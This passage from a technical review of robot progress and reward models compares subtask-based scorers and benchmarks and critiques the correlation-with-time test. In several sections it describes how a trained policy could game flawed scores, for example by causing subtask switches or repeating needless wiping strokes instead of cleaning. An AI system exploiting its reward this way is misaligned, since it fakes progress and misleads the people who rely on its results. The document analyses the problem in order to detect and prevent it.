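The table gives the models' errors, in subtasks, on five long assembly tasks. Every model except GPT-6 learned from 15 labelled recordings of each task. GPT-6 had no such training but, like Grana, selected a subtask and then estimated progress within it.

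| Task | Most subtasks | GPT-6 | SARM | SARM2 | Robometer | Grana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 3 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Fire truck | 9 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| Airplane | 9 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Red car | 10 | 0.52 | 1.12 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| Pupgo car | 18 | 1.81 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

Two comparisons isolate the effect of dividing the task. On the airplane, the researchers trained the same base model to estimate whole-task progress either directly or through subtasks. Using subtasks reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.38 with 15 recordings and from 0.36 to 0.31 with 100. For GPT-6 on the red car, using subtasks reduced the error from 1.58 to 0.52.

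The reference curves in these tests follow Grana's own labelling rules. A low error shows that a model reproduces those rules, including their assumptions about how much dropping a screw reduces progress.

### Policies trained on Grana's scores

In two offline reinforcement learning experiments, Grana scored recordings of tasks absent from its training data. The resulting policies inserted a star-shaped piece in 65% of 20 trials and moved tubes from a box to a rack in 67% of 12 trials. The best results with other reward models were 50% and 42%.

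For the airplane and the red car, the researchers weighted imitation by the change in score, using 1 for high, 0.5 for intermediate and 0 for low changes. The table gives successes in 12 trials.

| Task and round | Equal weights | Weights from SARM2 | Weights from Grana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane, round 1 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Red car, round 1 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Airplane, round 2 | 6 | – | 9 |
| Red car, round 2 | 5 | – | 8 |

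Grana did better than equal weights in all four comparisons, by only two or three successes each time, and in total it succeeded in 31 of 48 trials against 21. Round 2 is more informative about progress scores because all the newly collected attempts had succeeded, so a success signal alone couldn't have picked out the useful actions in them.

The weight thresholds are lenient towards reversals. In the 12-second peg example, a score that followed the labels exactly would give the withdrawal a weight of 0.5, so the policy would still learn from it. But the same rule would also give 0.5 to most of the robot's 19-second detour with the drill, because the score stays constant there. Only the moment the screw is lost would get 0.

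### Four strokes as four subtasks

The whiteboard task seems easy to divide, with one subtask for each stroke. If k strokes are complete and s is the fraction of the current stroke that is done, the score is (k + s)/4, the same as the stroke counter produced. This score is correct throughout the task, provided the list has the right number of strokes and the model selects the right subtask.

The number of strokes is often unknown in advance. If a dirtier board needs six strokes but the subtask list has only four, the progress score reaches 1 while a third of the dirt remains.

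The model also has to select the right stroke, and a description such as "third stroke" doesn't help when the dirt is invisible. SARM's input covers about eight seconds, and a 100-frame stroke takes 3.3 seconds at 30 frames per second. SARM could therefore recognise the first two strokes, because its input would still include the start of the wiping. By the end of the third stroke, its recent frames would show only wiping, as they would at the end of the fourth. The first frame of the attempt is the same in both cases, so it doesn't help distinguish them. REMORA retains information for longer, but its comparison with SARM didn't test counting.

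Grana's training targets don't solve this either. Suppose the model can't tell the strokes apart and always selects the second. Its target for local progress is 0 during the first stroke, s during the second, and 1 during the third and fourth. The average is (2 + s)/4, so the whole-task score is

(1 + (2 + s)/4)/4 = 0.375 + s/16

This is another sawtooth, with teeth a quarter as high as the two-frame estimator's. If the model instead selected the third stroke, the score would be 0.5625 + s/16. Each switch from the second stroke to the third would raise the score by 0.19 without any wiping, while a whole stroke would raise it by only 0.06. A policy that was rewarded for increases in the score but not penalized for decreases could earn more reward by causing these switches than by cleaning.

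Treating all the wiping as one subtask avoids the need to count strokes, but the score still rises and falls within that subtask. Suppose the subtasks are picking up the sponge, wiping and putting the sponge away, and the score during wiping rises from 0.46 to 0.54 on every stroke before falling back. If the reward counts only increases in the score, 12 needless strokes would earn about as much as the whole task should. Dividing the task makes each increase smaller, but the robot can still repeat it without limit.

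All these versions need memory or a visible sign of the work done, as does TempoWAM's suggestion to label each phase separately.

### Undone work and alternative orders

The formula (k + p)/K assumes that the first k subtasks are complete and stay that way, as *Grana* acknowledges. It therefore can't represent a state in which an early subtask has come undone but later ones are still complete. Suppose the wing, mounted in the first subtask, falls off while the robot is inserting the screw in the seventh. If the model keeps selecting the screw subtask, the score doesn't reflect the lost wing. If it goes back to the wing subtask, the score falls to 0/9, although five other subtasks may still be complete.

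VICtoR checks the state of every listed object at each step, so it can detect that a drawer has closed again. But when the states match none of its stages, it defaults to the first stage. If it misreads a single object late in a task, the score could therefore drop almost to its starting value and recover a moment later. If the reward counted only increases in the score, the robot would earn reward for that recovery.

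A fixed order also causes a problem when several orders are valid. Suppose the list puts a car's left wheel before its right wheel, but the robot mounts the right wheel first. The model should select the left wheel as the first unfinished subtask, so the robot gets no credit yet for the right one. When the robot mounts the left wheel, the score rises by one subtask and then jumps by another, so the credit for the right wheel goes to the wrong movement. RoboLongR's reordered demonstrations can penalise valid alternatives in a similar way.

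A user can give Grana a different order of subtasks, but must choose it before the model scores the attempt. The score measures how well the robot follows the chosen procedure, which may not be the only good way to do the task.

### Scoring after the fact

Grana's policy-training experiments scored complete recordings, so the model could use frames from after the moment it was scoring. This makes needed reversals much easier to judge. In a recording of a jammed peg, later frames may show the straightened peg going in, which shows that withdrawing it was useful. Those frames aren't available when a robot's reward must be computed immediately.

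Scoring fixed recordings also gives a policy little opportunity to exploit errors, because it can't try new movements and repeat the ones that raise the score. Policies had more opportunity in the SARM2 experiments, where the robot collected about 100 new attempts per round, and in VICtoR and REDS, which scored attempts during practice. None of these experiments involved repeated strokes whose result isn't visible.

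One experiment did use Grana while the robot was working, with a smaller version of the model monitoring the assembly of a toy tractor. If the score stopped rising or the selected subtask skipped ahead, the robot paused, and a video model predicted the outcomes of four possible sets of actions. The robot then carried out the set whose predicted outcome scored highest. It completed 9 of 10 assemblies, compared with 2 of 10 without this planning.

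The policy couldn't learn to exploit the scores because its weights didn't change during the experiment. However, the planner discards all four options if the predicted score falls in every one. If Grana wrongly lowered its score for withdrawing a jammed peg, the planner would keep rejecting the movement the robot needed.

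## How progress models are tested, and what the tests miss

The most common test of a progress model checks whether its scores rise during a successful demonstration. This test gives full marks to a model that only tracks elapsed time, and it penalizes a model that correctly lowers its score when the robot drops something.

### Correlation with time

Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, formalised the test as *value-order correlation*. The model scores the frames of an expert video, and the test compares the order of the scores with the order of the frames. For n frames without tied scores, the usual rank correlation is

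ρ = 1 − 6(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between frame i's rank by score and its position in the video. A value of 1 means the two orders match, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

Suppose a robot drops a block after the fourth of ten frames, picks it up again and finishes the task.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
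|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct score | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Rank of correct score | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Clock | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The squared differences for the correct score add up to 28, so its correlation is 0.83. The clock's correlation is 1, even though it outputs 0.5 just after the drop, when the correct score is 0.15.

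Qin and colleagues compute the correlation only on successful attempts without setbacks and test retries separately, so a model isn't penalized for correctly reporting a setback. However, a model that only tracks elapsed time still gets a correlation of 1.

Brief setbacks barely affect a progress score's correlation with time. *UR-VC* (2026) corrects time-based progress labels for cloth handling, where a slipping grasp can put wrinkles back. At 13.4% of frames, its corrected score falls by more than 0.02 over about 1.7 seconds. The score still has a correlation of 0.98 with time, partly because the method permits only local corrections. A score based only on elapsed time would miss all of these setbacks and have a correlation of 1.

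Rank correlation also ignores how much the score changes. A score that rose from 0.500 to 0.501 without ever falling would have a rank correlation of 1, but it would give a policy almost no reward.

The test detects averaging across repeated strokes, because the sawtooth score from the whiteboard example has a correlation of only 1/n with time for n strokes, or 0.25 for four. But the test can't distinguish a model that counts strokes from one that measures time, because both get a correlation of 1.

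Some evidence suggests that the correlation predicts usefulness. Ma and colleagues weighted imitation learning by the changes in their model's scores on seven real tasks, with ten trials each. Of the five tasks where the correlation was above 0.4, weighting improved the policy on four and made no difference on one. On the other two tasks, where the correlation was below 0.2, weighting made the policy worse. However, their model, GVL, wasn't given the order of the frames, so it couldn't have achieved a high correlation by basing its scores on elapsed time.

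### Hiding the time from the model

GVL prompts a general vision-language model to estimate how much of the task is complete in each frame, as a percentage. When Ma and colleagues supplied the frames in order, the model tended to output steadily rising scores whatever the video showed, so the correlation between the scores and the frames' original order was much the same for successes and failures. GVL therefore shuffles the frames and tells the model only which one came first. With shuffled frames, a simple cutoff on this correlation correctly classified 71% of attempts at six simulated tasks as successes or failures.

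Shuffling also removes the information needed to count strokes. If the dirt on the whiteboard is invisible, a shuffled set of frames doesn't show which pass across the middle came first. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their measure suits tasks whose frames have a unique order, and that wiping and stirring may be difficult.

In an ablation of ReWiND, Zhang and colleagues gave the model more information about time by training a version with a position marker on every frame instead of only the first.

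| Test | First frame marked | Every frame marked |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with time on unseen demonstrations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Correct ranking of failed, nearly successful and successful attempts | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Average reward gap between adjacent levels of success | 0.41 | 0.33 |

Anyone choosing between the two versions by their correlation with time would pick the one that was worse at judging attempts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the second version learned to predict rising rewards regardless of its input. This is one comparison, with six attempts per task, and it didn't test how the change affected policy training.

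### Accuracy and usefulness

In their survey, Zhang and colleagues distinguish faithful progress estimates from useful rewards. A reward can improve a policy without measuring progress accurately, and an accurate estimate may be too noisy, sparse or slow to control a robot. Most of the alternatives to correlation test only one of these properties.

The most direct test of accuracy is the average error against a reference curve. This test would catch the whiteboard sawtooth, whose average error is 0.25. But someone has to decide which curve is correct, and *Grana*'s error measure, for example, depends on its own labelling rules.

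An average error can also hide a short but important mistake. Suppose a model scores a 200-frame peg insertion perfectly except during a 20-frame withdrawal, when its score is 0.14 too low. Its average error is only 0.014, close to the errors that Wang and colleagues reported on their parcel task. But the low score in those 20 frames may teach a robot to keep pushing instead of withdrawing.

*Event2Reward* describes two tests that examine such moments more closely. Suboptimal-Value-Bench converts marked hesitations and retries into reference curves. REBOOT marks the phases, failures and recoveries in precision assembly and evaluates each phase separately, so a brief withdrawal isn't averaged out over the whole recording.

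Ranking whole attempts, as in the ReWiND test, doesn't require an exact progress curve. It can show that a model gives less reward to failures, but not where the mistake happened. A model may also be able to rank attempts correctly from video length alone. When training Robometer to compare two attempts, Liang and colleagues cut both to eight frames so that it can't use length as a sign of quality. A wiping test needs a similar precaution because a robot that makes too few strokes usually finishes early, so elapsed time alone would be enough to rank the attempt correctly. RARM's cloth-folding comparison also uses whole attempts, but it applies a reward rule first, which brings it closer to the rewards a policy would receive.

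Paired tests change one thing about a video and check whether the score changes too. RoboLongR's test swaps segments to check whether the model detects the wrong order. The TempoWAM test also used altered videos, but for training. Neither test changes the number of repetitions.

Training a policy with a progress model is the most direct test of the model's usefulness. But according to the survey, the policy's success rate also depends on how the robot explores, how the policy is designed and how the experimenters reset the scene. In ReWiND's real-robot experiments, a person also signalled success, which earned the robot a bonus and ended the attempt, so the success rates reflect that signal as well as the progress scores.

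### A benchmark with repeated actions

*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested progress models on 35 tasks for two-armed robots, 15 in simulation and 20 in the real world. In eight of them, the robot returns to states that look alike but represent different amounts of progress. In four of these, the robot repeats one action five times: pressing a button, striking a drum, pumping soap or shaking seasoning over skewers. In another, it has to press two buttons the number of times shown on cards.

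The benchmark measures the usual correlation with time on these eight tasks. On the others, it also plays each successful video forward and then backward as one continuous clip. The score should rise in the first half and fall in the second, and the benchmark averages the two halves' correlations with the expected direction. A score that only tracks elapsed time gets 1 for the first half and −1 for the second, which average to 0.

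The table gives results for some of the models. ProcVLM and Robo-Dopamine 2.0 had one demonstration of each task, and the others had none.

| Model | Ordinary demonstrations | Tasks with look-alike states | Forward, then backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Flora | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| TOPReward (32B) | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.25 |
| RoboReward (8B) | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
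| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.89 |
| ProcVLM (2B) | 0.91 | 0.24 | 0.91 |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 (8B) | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.94 |
| Robometer (4B) | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.89 |

Flora, which grades how fully an attempt has achieved the task, is a different system from the FLORA that computes progress from 3D points.

Robometer's results match the pattern expected from aliasing. Its scores track progress on ordinary tasks and reflect when those tasks run backward, but they have almost no correlation with time when states recur. A perfect five-tooth sawtooth would have a correlation with time of 0.2. Robometer again received only eight frames, which may have left out many of the repetitions.

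TOPReward behaves much more like a clock. On the simulated button-counting task it had the highest correlation of any model, 0.97, even though the researchers had removed the timestamps from its video input. But its score often kept rising when a video ran backward. A smaller version of TOPReward is also unstable on the tasks with look-alike states, which would be surprising if it were counting actions. Its correlation of 0.39 rose to 0.81 with a different robot and fell to 0.18 in different surroundings.

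GPT-6.1 Sol and Flora did well on all three measures, which is the best evidence yet that a model can follow progress through repeated actions. GPT-6.1 Sol was explicitly instructed to keep credit for completed work and remove it if the work came undone. Flora received up to 64 frames from the recording so far. The instruction and the frames may explain part of their advantage, but the models also differ in size and training.

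Even these results don't establish that either model counts repetitions. The backward test uses different tasks from the test with look-alike states, so a model could respond to visible reversals in one and rely on elapsed time in the other. Every recording of a repeated task also ends in success with the right number of repetitions. Liu and colleagues check whether scores change when the instruction doesn't match the video, but not on the repeated tasks, so the benchmark doesn't show whether a model would give three drum strikes a lower score when the instruction asks for five.

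The backward test wouldn't work on wiping. A whiteboard stroke goes from left to right and back, so it looks the same in reverse. A model that correctly counted four strokes would reach a progress score of 1 halfway through the clip and stay there, because four more strokes don't make the board dirty again. The test would give that model 0 for the second half, and would give 1 to a model that wrongly lowered its progress score.

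### Recoveries and jitter

*RoboValue* also contains the broadest test of needed corrections. In each recording, a robot makes a mistake and then carries on, corrects it, or tries to correct it and fails. The score should fall during the mistake and rise while the robot tries to correct it. It should then keep rising if the correction succeeds and fall if it doesn't. A model passes a recording only if its score moves in the right direction during every part. The best model, Robo-Dopamine 2.0, passed 39% of the recordings, compared with 17% for random scores.

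During corrections that went on to succeed, Robometer's score rose in 55% of cases and GPT-6.1 Sol's in 73%. After corrections that failed, their scores fell in only 45% and 48% of cases. A policy rewarded for increases in either score could therefore often keep the reward for a correction that failed. The results combine many kinds of mistake, so they don't measure how well the models score a jammed peg specifically.

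Another measure in the benchmark divides the net change in a score during an expert demonstration by the total of all its rises and falls, then multiplies the result by the share of time in which the score changes at all. Robometer averages 0.18. If its score changed at almost every sample, then in a demonstration with a net rise of 1, the score would rise by a total of about 3.3 and fall by a total of about 2.3. A rule that rewarded only increases would give that demonstration a total reward of about 3.3 when it should give 1.

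A clock gets a perfect 1 on this measure too, so smoothness is useful only together with a test that a clock fails.

### A test for wiping

None of these tests combines wrong counts, strokes without contact and policy training. A suitable test could use the four-stroke whiteboard in a simulator that tracks the dirt but does not render it. The first part would be four 400-frame videos with the same scene and the same instruction, to wipe the board four times. The table shows the scores that four idealised models would give at the moment that best separates the models.

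| Video and moment | Correct score | Clock | Sawtooth | Counter of arm movements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four strokes, at the end | 1 | 1 | 0.625 | 1 |
| Two strokes at half speed, at the end | 0.5 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| Six faster strokes, after the fourth (frame 267) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.625 | 1 |
| Four strokes just above the board, at the end | 0 | 1 | 0.625 | 1 |

The clock's scores correlate perfectly with time in all four videos but are correct only in the first. The movement counter fails only when the sponge doesn't touch the board. The camera has to show the gap between the sponge and the board, and people watching the same videos should be able to tell which strokes don't make contact. Otherwise a model could fail because the video lacks the information.

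Adding versions of each video with pauses and uneven speeds would make the test harder to pass by luck. The instruction should also vary. For example, if the instruction is "wipe the board twice", predicted progress should be 1 at the end of the two-stroke video.

A model that passed could still be exploitable, because the videos contain only the mistakes their designers thought of. In the second part, a policy that can already wipe would practise with the model's scores as its only reward. The policy should receive the true number of completed strokes as an input, so that it doesn't fail just because it lacks memory. Separate training runs would use the signed change, the positive part of the change and the highest-so-far rule, since each allows different exploits.

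The experimenters would record the learned reward, the dirt removed and the number of strokes in every attempt. If the reward kept rising during training while the dirt removed stayed level or fell, the policy would be exploiting the model. A control policy trained on the simulator's measure of dirt removed would show whether the task was learnable. The experimenters could then add videos of the highest-reward attempts that left the board dirty to the test set for the next model.
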